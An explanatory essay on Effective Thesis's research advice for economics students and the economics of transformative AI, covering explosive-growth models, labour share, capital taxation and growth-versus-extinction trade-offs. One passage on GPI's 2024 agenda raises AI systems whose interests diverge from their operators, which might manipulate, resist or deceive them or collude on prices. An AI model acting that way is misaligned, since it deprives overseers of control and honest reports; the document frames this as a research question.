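# Effective Thesis's economics research directions and their questions on transformative AI

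## What does Effective Thesis suggest to economics students, and what did it take from the Global Priorities Institute?

Effective Thesis is a nonprofit that helps university students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, choose research topics of high social value. David Janku founded it in June 2017 with support from the Czech Effective Altruism Association. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, through evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited money and time. The project began as a way to steer student research towards the problems the movement ranks highest. In *Effective Thesis project review*, Janku and Kulveit (2018) reasoned that most European degrees require a thesis, students spend hundreds of hours on it, and most of them struggle to find a subject. Researchers also tend to stay close to the subject they start with, so a suggestion when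 they are choosing a thesis topic may redirect their whole career.

For economics, Effective Thesis drew most directly on the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which did research in philosophy, economics and psychology at the University of Oxford. GPI opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, leaving its papers and agendas online. According to its *History of GPI*, it hosted 20 academic workshops and ran a predoctoral programme that sent young economists on to places such as Stanford and MIT. Philip Trammell, an economist who helped write GPI's 2019 and 2020 agendas, also belonged to Effective Thesis's network of experts and advised its students on economic theory.

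GPI called its subject global priorities research, meaning research on how to do the most good with limited resources. Much of it starts from longtermism, the view that which actions are best today depends mainly on their effects on the very long-term future. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) bases this view on the premises that all of an action's effects count, direct or indirect, and that they count equally whenever and wherever they occur. Anyone who accepts these premises will care a great deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

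AI could cause such a catastrophe, and it could also mark a break in economic history. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, define it more precisely as AI that ends the long stability of growth in output per person, of the labour share (the fraction of national income paid to workers), or of both.

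### The economics page

Effective Thesis's page for economists, *How can economics research help to solve global problems?*, was first published on 5/12/2022. This probably means 5 December rather than 12 May, since the project is European.

Effective Thesis recommends 19 research directions to economics students. They include chronic pain, mental health, pandemic governance, war between great powers, the governance of outer space and ways to feed everyone after a nuclear winter. Four of the 19 concern animals or substitutes for animal products. Only one is about AI, and it covers how to govern the technology without mentioning growth or wages.

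The page also lists nine outside sources of questions. They include GPI's agenda, an agenda for AI governance, a reading list on the economics of institutions, and agendas from the Happier Lives Institute (on wellbeing), the Sentience Institute (on animal advocacy) and the funder Open Philanthropy.

The page has two sentences on the economics of AI. One refers students to a collection of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the other cites Trammell and Korinek's review as an example of work on the subject. Both appear under the heading of how economists can help map existential risks, although the review is about models of output and wages. None of the three online versions of the page has its own list of AI questions, and the shortest, Effective Thesis' *Economics*, also omits the 19 directions.

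Older pages for other disciplines were more specific. In November 2019 the GitHub user hnykda (2019), apparently the project's programmer Dan Hnyk, posted a copy of them. The pages for agricultural science and biology linked to example topics under several of the broad paths. A few of these topics would have suited an economist: the impact of economic growth on animal welfare, the economics of alternative foods, and the welfare economics of wild animal suffering.

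By 2022, Effective Thesis's advice to economics students had become general. The organisation tells them that a thesis will probably have to be narrow, such as a study of one industry, one policy or one group of people. It adds that students can be useful by choosing a topic that informs other researchers who study economic metrics or trends, and it offers a coach who can introduce them to those researchers.

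### Three borrowed questions

GPI's own questions appear in a separate Effective Thesis profile, *Global priorities research*, which is dated 9/1/2023 and written for economics and philosophy students. Two GPI philosophers, Hayden Wilkinson and David Thorstad, commented on the profile. It quotes three questions for economists.

One question is how to model the permanent costs of a catastrophe. GPI suggests calling a risk existential to the extent that it threatens a large, permanent negative shock to the later path of growth. Whether the shock is permanent greatly affects the size of the loss. Suppose a disaster cuts output by 10% for good, output would otherwise grow at a rate g of 2% a year, and the discount rate r (the yearly rate at which future costs count for less) is 4%. The loss in present value is 0.10/(r − g), or five years of today's output. If output instead recovers steadily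 over ten years, the loss is only about half a year's output. As r falls towards g, the cost of the permanent loss grows without limit, so the answer depends heavily on how the student discounts.

Another question is whether economic growth is a good stand-in for long-term wellbeing. Governments and philanthropists generally treat it as one. But growth driven by technology may raise existential risks, and growth of any kind may bring climate change and more meat consumption. GPI even asks whether the correlation between consumption growth and long-term wellbeing is positive at all, given what drives growth now.

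The remaining question is pure theory. GPI wanted to know when the Fundamental Theorems of Welfare Economics still hold if people are altruistic, and what could replace them when they don't. According to the theorems, competitive markets under ideal conditions reach outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and a market can reach any such outcome once wealth has been suitably redistributed. Textbook proofs assume that people care only about their own consumption, which isn't true of altruists. If two donors care about the same poor family, each benefits from the other's gift, so each has a reason to give less, and the family may get less than both donors would like.

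All three questions come word for word from the 2019 edition of *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues), which was about four years old when the profile appeared. In the October 2020 edition, the first two questions are no longer in their original sections. The third is still there, with two new citations and "in cases that they do not" changed to "in cases where they do not". The profile also cites a book by the philosopher Toby Ord as forthcoming, although it came out in 2020.

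The questions for philosophers in the same profile follow the 2020 wording, so philosophy students got the newer agenda and economics students the older one, probably by accident. This is unfortunate for anyone interested in AI, because in the 2020 edition Greaves and colleagues ask whether rapid improvements in AI will bring a significantly higher growth rate. They also ask whether the risk of extinction will fall as richer societies spend more on safety, and connect this question with a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The profile includes Aschenbrenner's paper in its reading list but neither question. Its three economics questions mention AI once, in a list of dangers where "artificial superintelligence" follows nuclear accidents and engineered pandemics.

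Apart from choosing the questions, Effective Thesis adapted very little for economists. It did remove the tags that GPI had put under every question to show the subfield. For instance, GPI had tagged the question about catastrophes "time-series econometrics" and "macroeconomic theory", and the one about altruists "microeconomic theory". Removing the tags seems a pity, since students could see from them at a glance what training a question would take.

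Effective Thesis did paraphrase GPI's questions in its list for philosophers, but it reversed one of them. GPI had asked whether longtermists should worry more about avoiding the worst futures than about securing the best ones. The profile's version has altruists caring more about bringing about the best futures, but then quotes GPI's reasons for the opposite priority.

GPI wrote both editions for academics and did not mean its questions to be thesis topics. In 2020, Greaves and colleagues stressed that their "relatively broad research themes" each needed significant further work before they would yield questions for single papers. Effective Thesis leaves that work to the student and the coach.

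Students can do this kind of research. The 2020 agenda cites a 2019 bachelor's thesis by Caroline Olsson and Gustav Alexandrie at Stockholm University, an empirical analysis of income and animal farming. The thesis addresses a part of a very large question, how long-term growth relates to animal welfare, that can be studied with data. Alexandrie also contributed to the 2020 agenda and worked at GPI.

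### The separate economics agenda of 2024

In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute replaced its joint agenda with separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. The institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) has two sections on AI, which in 2020 had been part of a question about growth rates.

GPI said it chose questions that were relevant to the decisions of people trying to do good and that earlier research had left relatively unexplored. It reasoned that each further study of a well-researched topic tends to add less. The agenda has no question on jobs or wages as such because GPI judged that economists had already done important research on AI and labour markets but had studied AI's broader consequences in much less detail.

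One question, from the Global Priorities Institute, is how likely it is that bottlenecks would prevent AI from causing explosive growth. Some economists expect AI to make world output grow far faster than it ever has (30% a year is a common threshold for explosive growth). Others answer that a few tasks will be hard to automate and will hold back everything that depends on them.

GPI asked how governments should regulate a technology when they learn about it partly by letting people use it. A moratorium prevents harm but also cuts off the evidence that would show whether it was needed, and releasing the technology to get that evidence may cause the harm. GPI also asked how politics and lobbying change the answer.

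Advanced AI may give companies and other private bodies unprecedented power and entrench existing inequalities. The Global Priorities Institute asked what economic models predict for political institutions if this happens, and how those institutions should govern such powerful bodies.

The section on artificial agents is the most unusual. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another who has different interests and often knows more, as when a firm's owner relies on a manager. The standard remedies are contracts, monitoring and mechanism design (writing the rules of an interaction so that people do best by being honest). The Global Priorities Institute proposed applying these tools to AI systems whose interests differ from those of the people they work for.

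Economics students could study which rules would lead an AI system to report truthfully, how monitoring should change as people delegate more to it, and whether theorists can describe a "corrigible" agent, one with no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive its operators. They could also study how AI systems deal with one another. These systems may be able to inspect or simulate each other and make binding promises in ways that people cannot. This could make them better at cooperating, but also at colluding, for example when rival firms let them set prices.

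GPI's rule for choosing questions suits a research institute better than an undergraduate. A neglected question leaves room to say something new, but a student who picks one will probably lack a dataset, a standard method or a supervisor in their department. Students would find all three most easily for questions about labour markets, which GPI set aside.

Students may not have come across the new agenda anyway, because Effective Thesis' directory, *Explore research agendas related to the topics we recommend*, doesn't list it. The directory does list GPI's general agenda, but under institutional decision-making, where someone curious about AI and growth is unlikely to look.

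### From topic lists to coaching

In its first year, Effective Thesis offered specific topics that it had asked effective altruist organisations to supply, with modest results. Janku and Kulveit counted 12 students working on topics from the site and a budget of £5,400, or about £450 per student. That budget excludes about 1,500 hours of the team's own labour, or 125 hours per student. They expected each student to spend 200 to 300 hours on the thesis. A Google grant worth up to $10,000 a month in advertising had not brought in any students who wanted one of the topics.

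The organisations had little time to propose topics, so the list leaned towards wild animal suffering, where the researchers had been most cooperative. Many topics were interesting but probably too hard for a master's or even a doctoral thesis, and suitable supervisors were difficult to find. Janku and Kulveit therefore moved to individual coaching.

A commenter on the review disagreed. They had given their own topic list to undergraduates whose economics dissertations they supervised at the universities of Essex and Exeter, and said this "seemed to work well". That is one supervisor's impression, and the proposals were of a different kind from GPI's. They included cost-effectiveness estimates, meta-analyses and new analyses of data that charities already hold. One suggestion was to model an athlete's lifetime income by sport, age, gender and ranking, so that a charity that raises money from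 athletes would know whom to approach. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Janku and Kulveit had found that large topics fail as thesis topics, and the supervisor was defending small ones that came with a dataset and a client.

Coaching drew more students. In its second-year update, from May 2019, Effective Thesis reported 111 applications in five months, about a third of which ended with a student using the advice. Those students rated its usefulness at 7.3 out of 10. Coaches usually gave one call of about an hour, and their effect was limited mainly because they did not suggest specific enough topics. Janku nevertheless stopped promoting specific topics and turned to general paths for each discipline, while conceding that specific topics would still do the most to raise the project's impact. When a reader asked whether anyone had used the students' research, Janku replied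 that the direct use of theses had become a lower priority than the skills students gained and their later careers.

The project had grown a good deal by 2022. Effective Thesis's *Activities and Impact Evaluation* for June 2021 to June 2022 reports 501 new applicants across all services, 294 applications for coaching, and spending of about $160,000. The team added 16 "high-impact cases", people whose expected impact the team believed it had raised the most, and estimated that the true number for the year was as high as 134.

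That estimate needs some caution because only about 18% of the 549 people surveyed replied. Scaling up 16 cases for the missing replies gives about 89, and an allowance for late reports presumably supplies the rest, but this assumes that non-respondents gained as much as respondents. Around 60% of users were already considerably engaged with effective altruism when they applied, so some might have found similar topics without help. Users also valued coaching more for career advice and contacts than for help in choosing a research topic, which is the most awkward finding for a project called Effective Thesis.

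Economics theses have come out of the project. The finished work on its *Success Stories* page includes Tom Houlden's "Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending", which is close to the advice on the economics page because it approaches existential risk through a single kind of public spending.

Effective Thesis later partly returned to listing research questions. In August 2024 its team was building the *AI Safety research questions database*, a prototype with columns for academic discipline, degree level and available funding. One entry is the question of where openly released AI belongs on a spectrum from ordinary software to nuclear weapons. The database is separate from the economics page and covers AI safety, so questions on growth or wages would not belong there.

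Effective Thesis' current home page, *Shape the Future Through Impactful Research*, describes the project's work as newsletters, topic articles and expert advice, without using the word "coaching". The three newsletters have more than 2,000 subscribers, and over 750 students have joined the online communities, which also run workshops. According to a notice on the page, the website is being updated and some pages may be missing.

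## Could advanced AI cause explosive growth, and who would receive the income?

Effective Thesis's economics page cites a review by Trammell and Korinek, a version of which was published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. They use one framework to study both growth and who receives the income. Most of their answers depend on how easily machines can do the work of people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If it is above 1, machines can largely replace workers, but if it is below 1, neither is much use without the other, so the scarcer of the two limits output.

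A simple version of their production function is

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, L is labour, and K is effective capital, or machines weighted by their productivity. ρ sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). With one unit of capital and one of labour, output is 1, and workers and owners get half each. Now suppose AI raises effective capital to 10 while labour stays at 1, and competitive employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output.

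| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (before the change) | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 1.82 | 91% | 1.65 |
| 2 (ρ = 0.5) | 4.33 | 24% | 1.04 |
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 5.50 | 9% | 0.50 |

With an elasticity of 2, output more than quadruples and the labour share falls from 50% to 24%, but the wage doubles because workers get a smaller share of a much larger output. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to only 1.82 times its starting level and can never exceed twice that level, however many machines people build. The labour share rises to 91% because machines are so plentiful that one more adds little output.

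The worker in this example earns more in the slower-growing economy until effective capital passes about 44 times its starting level. Beyond that point, the wage under an elasticity of 2 is higher and keeps rising, while the wage in the slower-growing economy can never exceed 2. A falling labour share is therefore not the same as a falling wage, although people often confuse the two.

When machines replace labour perfectly, the wage in the example doesn't change, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages end up where they were. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, though those in some occupations lose.

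Wages can also fall. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, investors choose between robots that work alone and equipment that people use. As robots improve, investors shift capital away from the equipment, which makes workers less productive. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages fall unless productivity there grows at least half as fast as the robots improve.

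Most estimates of today's elasticity are at or below 1, so the present economy looks more like the 0.5 row. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative when it makes capital such a close substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own, which roughly means moving the economy down the table to higher elasticities.

### Why research makes growth accelerate

In the example, capital jumps once, but in a growing economy people invest part of each year's output. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, a shortage of workers doesn't slow growth. Suppose each machine yields output worth half its own cost every year and people invest 40% of output. Ignoring wear, the stock of machines and output both grow by 20% a year. That is very fast by historical standards, but the growth rate stays constant.

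Growth accelerates if the machines also keep improving. A machine that earns back its full cost in a year would give 40% growth at the same rate of investment. Improvements come mostly from research, so the acceleration depends heavily on whether AI can do the research too.

Automated research creates a loop in which better technology raises output, higher output pays for more automated researchers, and they improve technology further. But ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which implies that 10% more research effort improves technology by roughly 3.3% in the long run. If that gain pays for 3.3% more researchers, they add another 1.1%, and the loop fades out. If 10% more effort improves technology by more than 10%, each round is larger than the one before and growth explodes.

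This ratio of technology gained to effort added is about 1/3 for the whole economy, but it varies widely between industries. Trammell and Korinek report about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for the efficiency of AI software. Both figures are probably too high if those fields benefited from ideas from elsewhere.

If the economy-wide figure is right, automating research alone would bring a burst of progress, possibly a large one, but no lasting acceleration. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. If AI also automates production, growth accelerates in their main model no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

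*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to many sectors, where discoveries in one help research in others. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite. Real output can't become infinite, so this is best read as very rapid growth until some limit that the model leaves out. Thomas Houlden, a co-author, seems to be the student whose thesis on pandemic spending Effective Thesis lists among its successes.

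Growth also depends on what kind of progress AI makes. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a lasting acceleration requires making automated researchers cheaper to run, which acts like growth in their population. But if AI can't also learn to do more kinds of research tasks, people become the limiting factor and growth slows.

### How much can a bottleneck hold back?

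In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth (30% a year or more) this century. They also summarise a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Davidson argues partly from history. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which sped up growth. This feedback loop ended around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restart it because output can buy more of them.

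Erdil and Besiroglu show that explosive growth is possible even without better technology, provided AI workers are cheap. From a common estimate of the brain's computing speed, they calculate that the computing power for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. Growth above 30% then requires saving about 20% of output, an ordinary rate for a rich country. The estimate of the brain's speed is the weak point. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, although they expected computing costs to keep halving about every two and a half years.

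The main objection comes from Baumol's cost disease. When some activities become much more productive, their products get cheaper and spending shifts towards activities that have hardly improved. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than computers had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

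Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify these "weak links". They estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. (Productivity here is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour.) In their simulations, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060. The paper is an early draft, and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had become automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

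Erdil and Besiroglu reply that enormous gains are possible despite bottlenecks. In their model, output needs every task, and AI makes some tasks almost free, so people and equipment move to the tasks that remain. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output can rise to 1/f² times its old level, where f is the share of tasks that remain. The limit is 4 times the old level if half the tasks remain, 100 times if a tenth remain, and 10,000 times if a hundredth remain.

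This reply makes a stronger case for how far output could rise than for how fast. A hundredfold rise averages 30% a year only if it takes about 17 years. Over 50 years, it averages just under 10% a year, which would be astonishing but not explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. The calculation also assumes almost unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu concede that all the computing hardware of 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

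*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives a much lower estimate. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. For instance, a 14% saving on tasks that make up 5% of the economy raises productivity by 0.7%. With the evidence then available, the paper estimates a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

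Acemoglu's multiplication works for tools that make a known set of tasks somewhat cheaper. It can't predict what happens if AI takes over most tasks or speeds up research, because both inputs came from early language models. His disagreement with Davidson and with Erdil and Besiroglu is therefore more about what AI will be able to do than about economics.

Natural resources are another possible bottleneck, and the one with the worst consequences for workers. Their owners now receive less than 5% of income. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would still raise growth more than tenfold under a standard assumption that keeps this share fixed. If technology improves by 1% a year, annual growth would rise from about 1.5% to 20%. But if machines are perfect substitutes for people and all technological progress improves the machines, wages fall towards zero even as output grows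 rapidly.

### Jobs, productivity and AI research in 2025 and 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on jobs. They use records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do, then compare the top two-fifths with the rest.

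Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, and this gap is up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no such gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and base pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers, much as one would expect from the production function.

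Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than at the ADP firms. Nearly half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job to AI.

Other studies find little effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which Trammell and Korinek cite, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found only modest productivity gains from language models. Several teams that looked at AI-exposed jobs as a whole found no widespread fall in employment, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree. In their sample, total employment rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. New graduates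 can fare badly while total employment grows because they are a small part of the workforce.

US productivity growth is good but not extraordinary. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annualised 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the increase over the full year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Jones puts long-run American growth at roughly 2% a year. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) reports consistent productivity growth since the pandemic, but also weak hiring. None of this resembles the start of explosive growth, and it is too early to tell how much of the productivity growth is due to AI.

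Given the models of accelerating growth, research is the first place to look. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much this helps. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It credited one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind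 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The October account deserves more weight because it is based on measurements. But both accounts could be true, since if ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be contributing a lot just to keep progress steady.

Trammell and Korinek caution that if explosive growth begins with automated research, ordinary economic statistics will show little sign of it beforehand. A lack of acceleration in those statistics is therefore only weak evidence against this version of the theory, so this version is also hard to test.

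### Who would own the gains

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out what different rates of AI progress would mean for American incomes by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

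These figures imply that owners of capital receive slightly more than the entire gain in the extreme scenario. For every 100 units of income without AI, workers would have received 60 and owners 40. In the extreme scenario there are 132 units, of which workers get about 59 and owners about 73. Workers' total income barely changes, but wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs end up 34% higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

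In standard models this would be temporary. Investors respond to high returns by building more machines until returns fall back to normal, and the gains then go to workers as higher wages. But this happens only if people are still needed for some of the work. Once machines can replace people in all of it, adding more machines no longer raises wages.

The division of income could become a problem even without explosive growth. Acemoglu, who expects very little growth from AI, still predicts a wider gap between capital and labour income. That gap may then widen further, since people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital.

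Much of the new capital income could go to a few AI companies. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead might become a large one, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that checks on the power of companies and states could erode. But an innovator's profits last only until a rival does better, so very rapid progress may leave no firm in the lead for long.

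*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) includes these issues among nine "Grand Challenges": income distribution, decision-making power, the transition to transformative AI, growth, innovation, geoeconomics, information flows, safety risks and human wellbeing. The list covers the labour questions that GPI left out in 2024, so an economics student may find it more useful than GPI's.

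The most direct remedy is to tax capital. Thomas Piketty proposed a global wealth tax in 2014, and Trammell and Korinek think AI may prove his worries about concentration right. The classic objection is that such taxes discourage investment, which lowers wages. This objection is much weaker when machines are perfect substitutes for people, because extra machines then don't raise wages.

Taxing the return on machines would still slow growth. In a standard model, savers' consumption grows at the after-tax return minus 2 percentage points. If machines return 20% a year, a 25% tax on that return cuts growth from 18% to 13%. Most people would probably accept 13%. A harder problem is that if one country imposes the tax alone, its data centres may move abroad.

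Shared ownership would give everyone some capital income. James Meade argued for it in 1964 with automation in mind, and Alaska already pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Critics object that governments would gain control over firms, and that a public fund buying AI shares at market prices pays for the profits investors already expect. To earn much more than the market return, the government would have to buy before investors expect those profits, or take the shares for less than they are worth, and taking them that way amounts to a tax. Citizens of countries without AI companies would get nothing unless their governments bought foreign shares.

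Some economists would rather steer technology towards tools that help workers than towards machines that replace them. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such steering can last, since it would mean permanently giving up the more productive option.

Competition policy, such as blocking mergers or making dominant firms open their systems to rivals, would lower prices and spread profits among more firms. Opponents answer that smaller firms would duplicate the large expense of training the best models, and that firms fund innovation because they hope for temporary monopoly profits. Even perfect competition would not restore the labour share. In the production-function example, every market is perfectly competitive, and workers' share of income still falls from 50% to 24%.

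## Is faster growth worth an existential risk, and how much should be spent to reduce the risk?

Effective Thesis borrowed from GPI the question of whether growth is still a good stand-in for long-term wellbeing if the technology behind it also raises existential risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones addresses one version of this question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). He supposes that AI could make everyone much richer but might also kill everyone, and calculates how long society should keep using it.

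In the simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction, which economists call the hazard rate. Society chooses how many years to run the AI and then stops. If it survives, it keeps its higher consumption forever and faces no further risk.

Each extra year therefore adds 10% to consumption, at the price of a 1% chance of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life. American estimates put it at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption is like a 6% cut in consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society carries on. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and society should stop when

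value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ hazard rate = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Curvature of utility | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
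|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The first two rows differ so much because wellbeing has an upper limit when the curvature is above 1. With a curvature of 2 and a year of life worth six times annual consumption, the average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could provide, so even infinite wealth would not be worth a risk of more than one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify almost any risk. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and most macroeconomists use values above 1, so the rows with curvature above 1 are more credible.

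The hazard rate matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by hazard is 5, which is below 6, and society should never start, whatever the curvature. The break-even hazard is about 1.7% a year. Jones describes both hazard rates as "completely made up", so readers can't use the model to decide whether to stop AI.

Differences in consumption help to explain why people disagree. With a curvature of 2, a person who consumes half the American average would accept a hazard of up to 4% a year in exchange for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept at most 0.8%.

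### Longer lives

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. With a curvature of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%, and with a curvature of 3, up to 1.9%. If AI medicine also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, these limits rise to 29% and 26.5%.

The jump is so large because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer. Jones discounts future wellbeing at 1% a year plus the death rate. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and a steady stream of wellbeing is worth about 67 times its yearly amount instead of 50. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, the lower death rate would justify a 25% risk of extinction even without any growth.

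With very little discounting, the limit rises above 90%. Such a high limit is hard to accept as a guide to policy. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones concedes that many people would consider extinction worse. The model also compares only developing AI now with never developing it. If a few years of safety research would lower the risk, society could wait and still get most of the medical benefit.

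### Could faster growth make the world safer?

In Jones's models, the world is perfectly safe once society gives up AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that the present danger would continue even if technology stood still, because humanity already has nuclear weapons and can engineer pathogens. Any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe, so long-term survival is possible only if the risk keeps falling towards zero. In that case, faster progress means less time in the dangerous stages.

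They expect the hazard to fall because safety is a luxury, which societies buy more of as they get richer. In their model,

hazard = k × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example through pandemic detection or bans on risky but profitable methods. k is a constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, but halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and uses the whole gain for safety therefore consumes as much as before at half the hazard.

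A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, and its hazard rises with technology. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and it has more to lose, so it spends more on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In the simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049. Civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

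The mechanism fails if technology creates danger faster than spending can remove it (α ≥ β in the formula). It also fails if the curvature of utility is 1 or less, because people then value extra consumption too much for safety spending to lower the hazard fast enough. High curvature therefore makes society cautious about AI in Jones's model and lets society survive in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

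Wealth also reduces risk only if someone spends it on safety. If safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on how rich society is, faster technology can outpace them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which an acceleration cuts the chance of survival to zero. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, no matter how much they consume. Competition between AI companies may have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that market structure and institutions affect the balance between speed and safety, so wealth alone doesn't determine it.

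David Thorstad, a philosopher who commented on Effective Thesis's profile, raised a different objection to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, consumption was the source of risk in that model, although technology more plausibly drives the worst dangers. In the newer model, technology is the source of risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the criticism. It does answer that objection, but the model still depends on governments responding sensibly.

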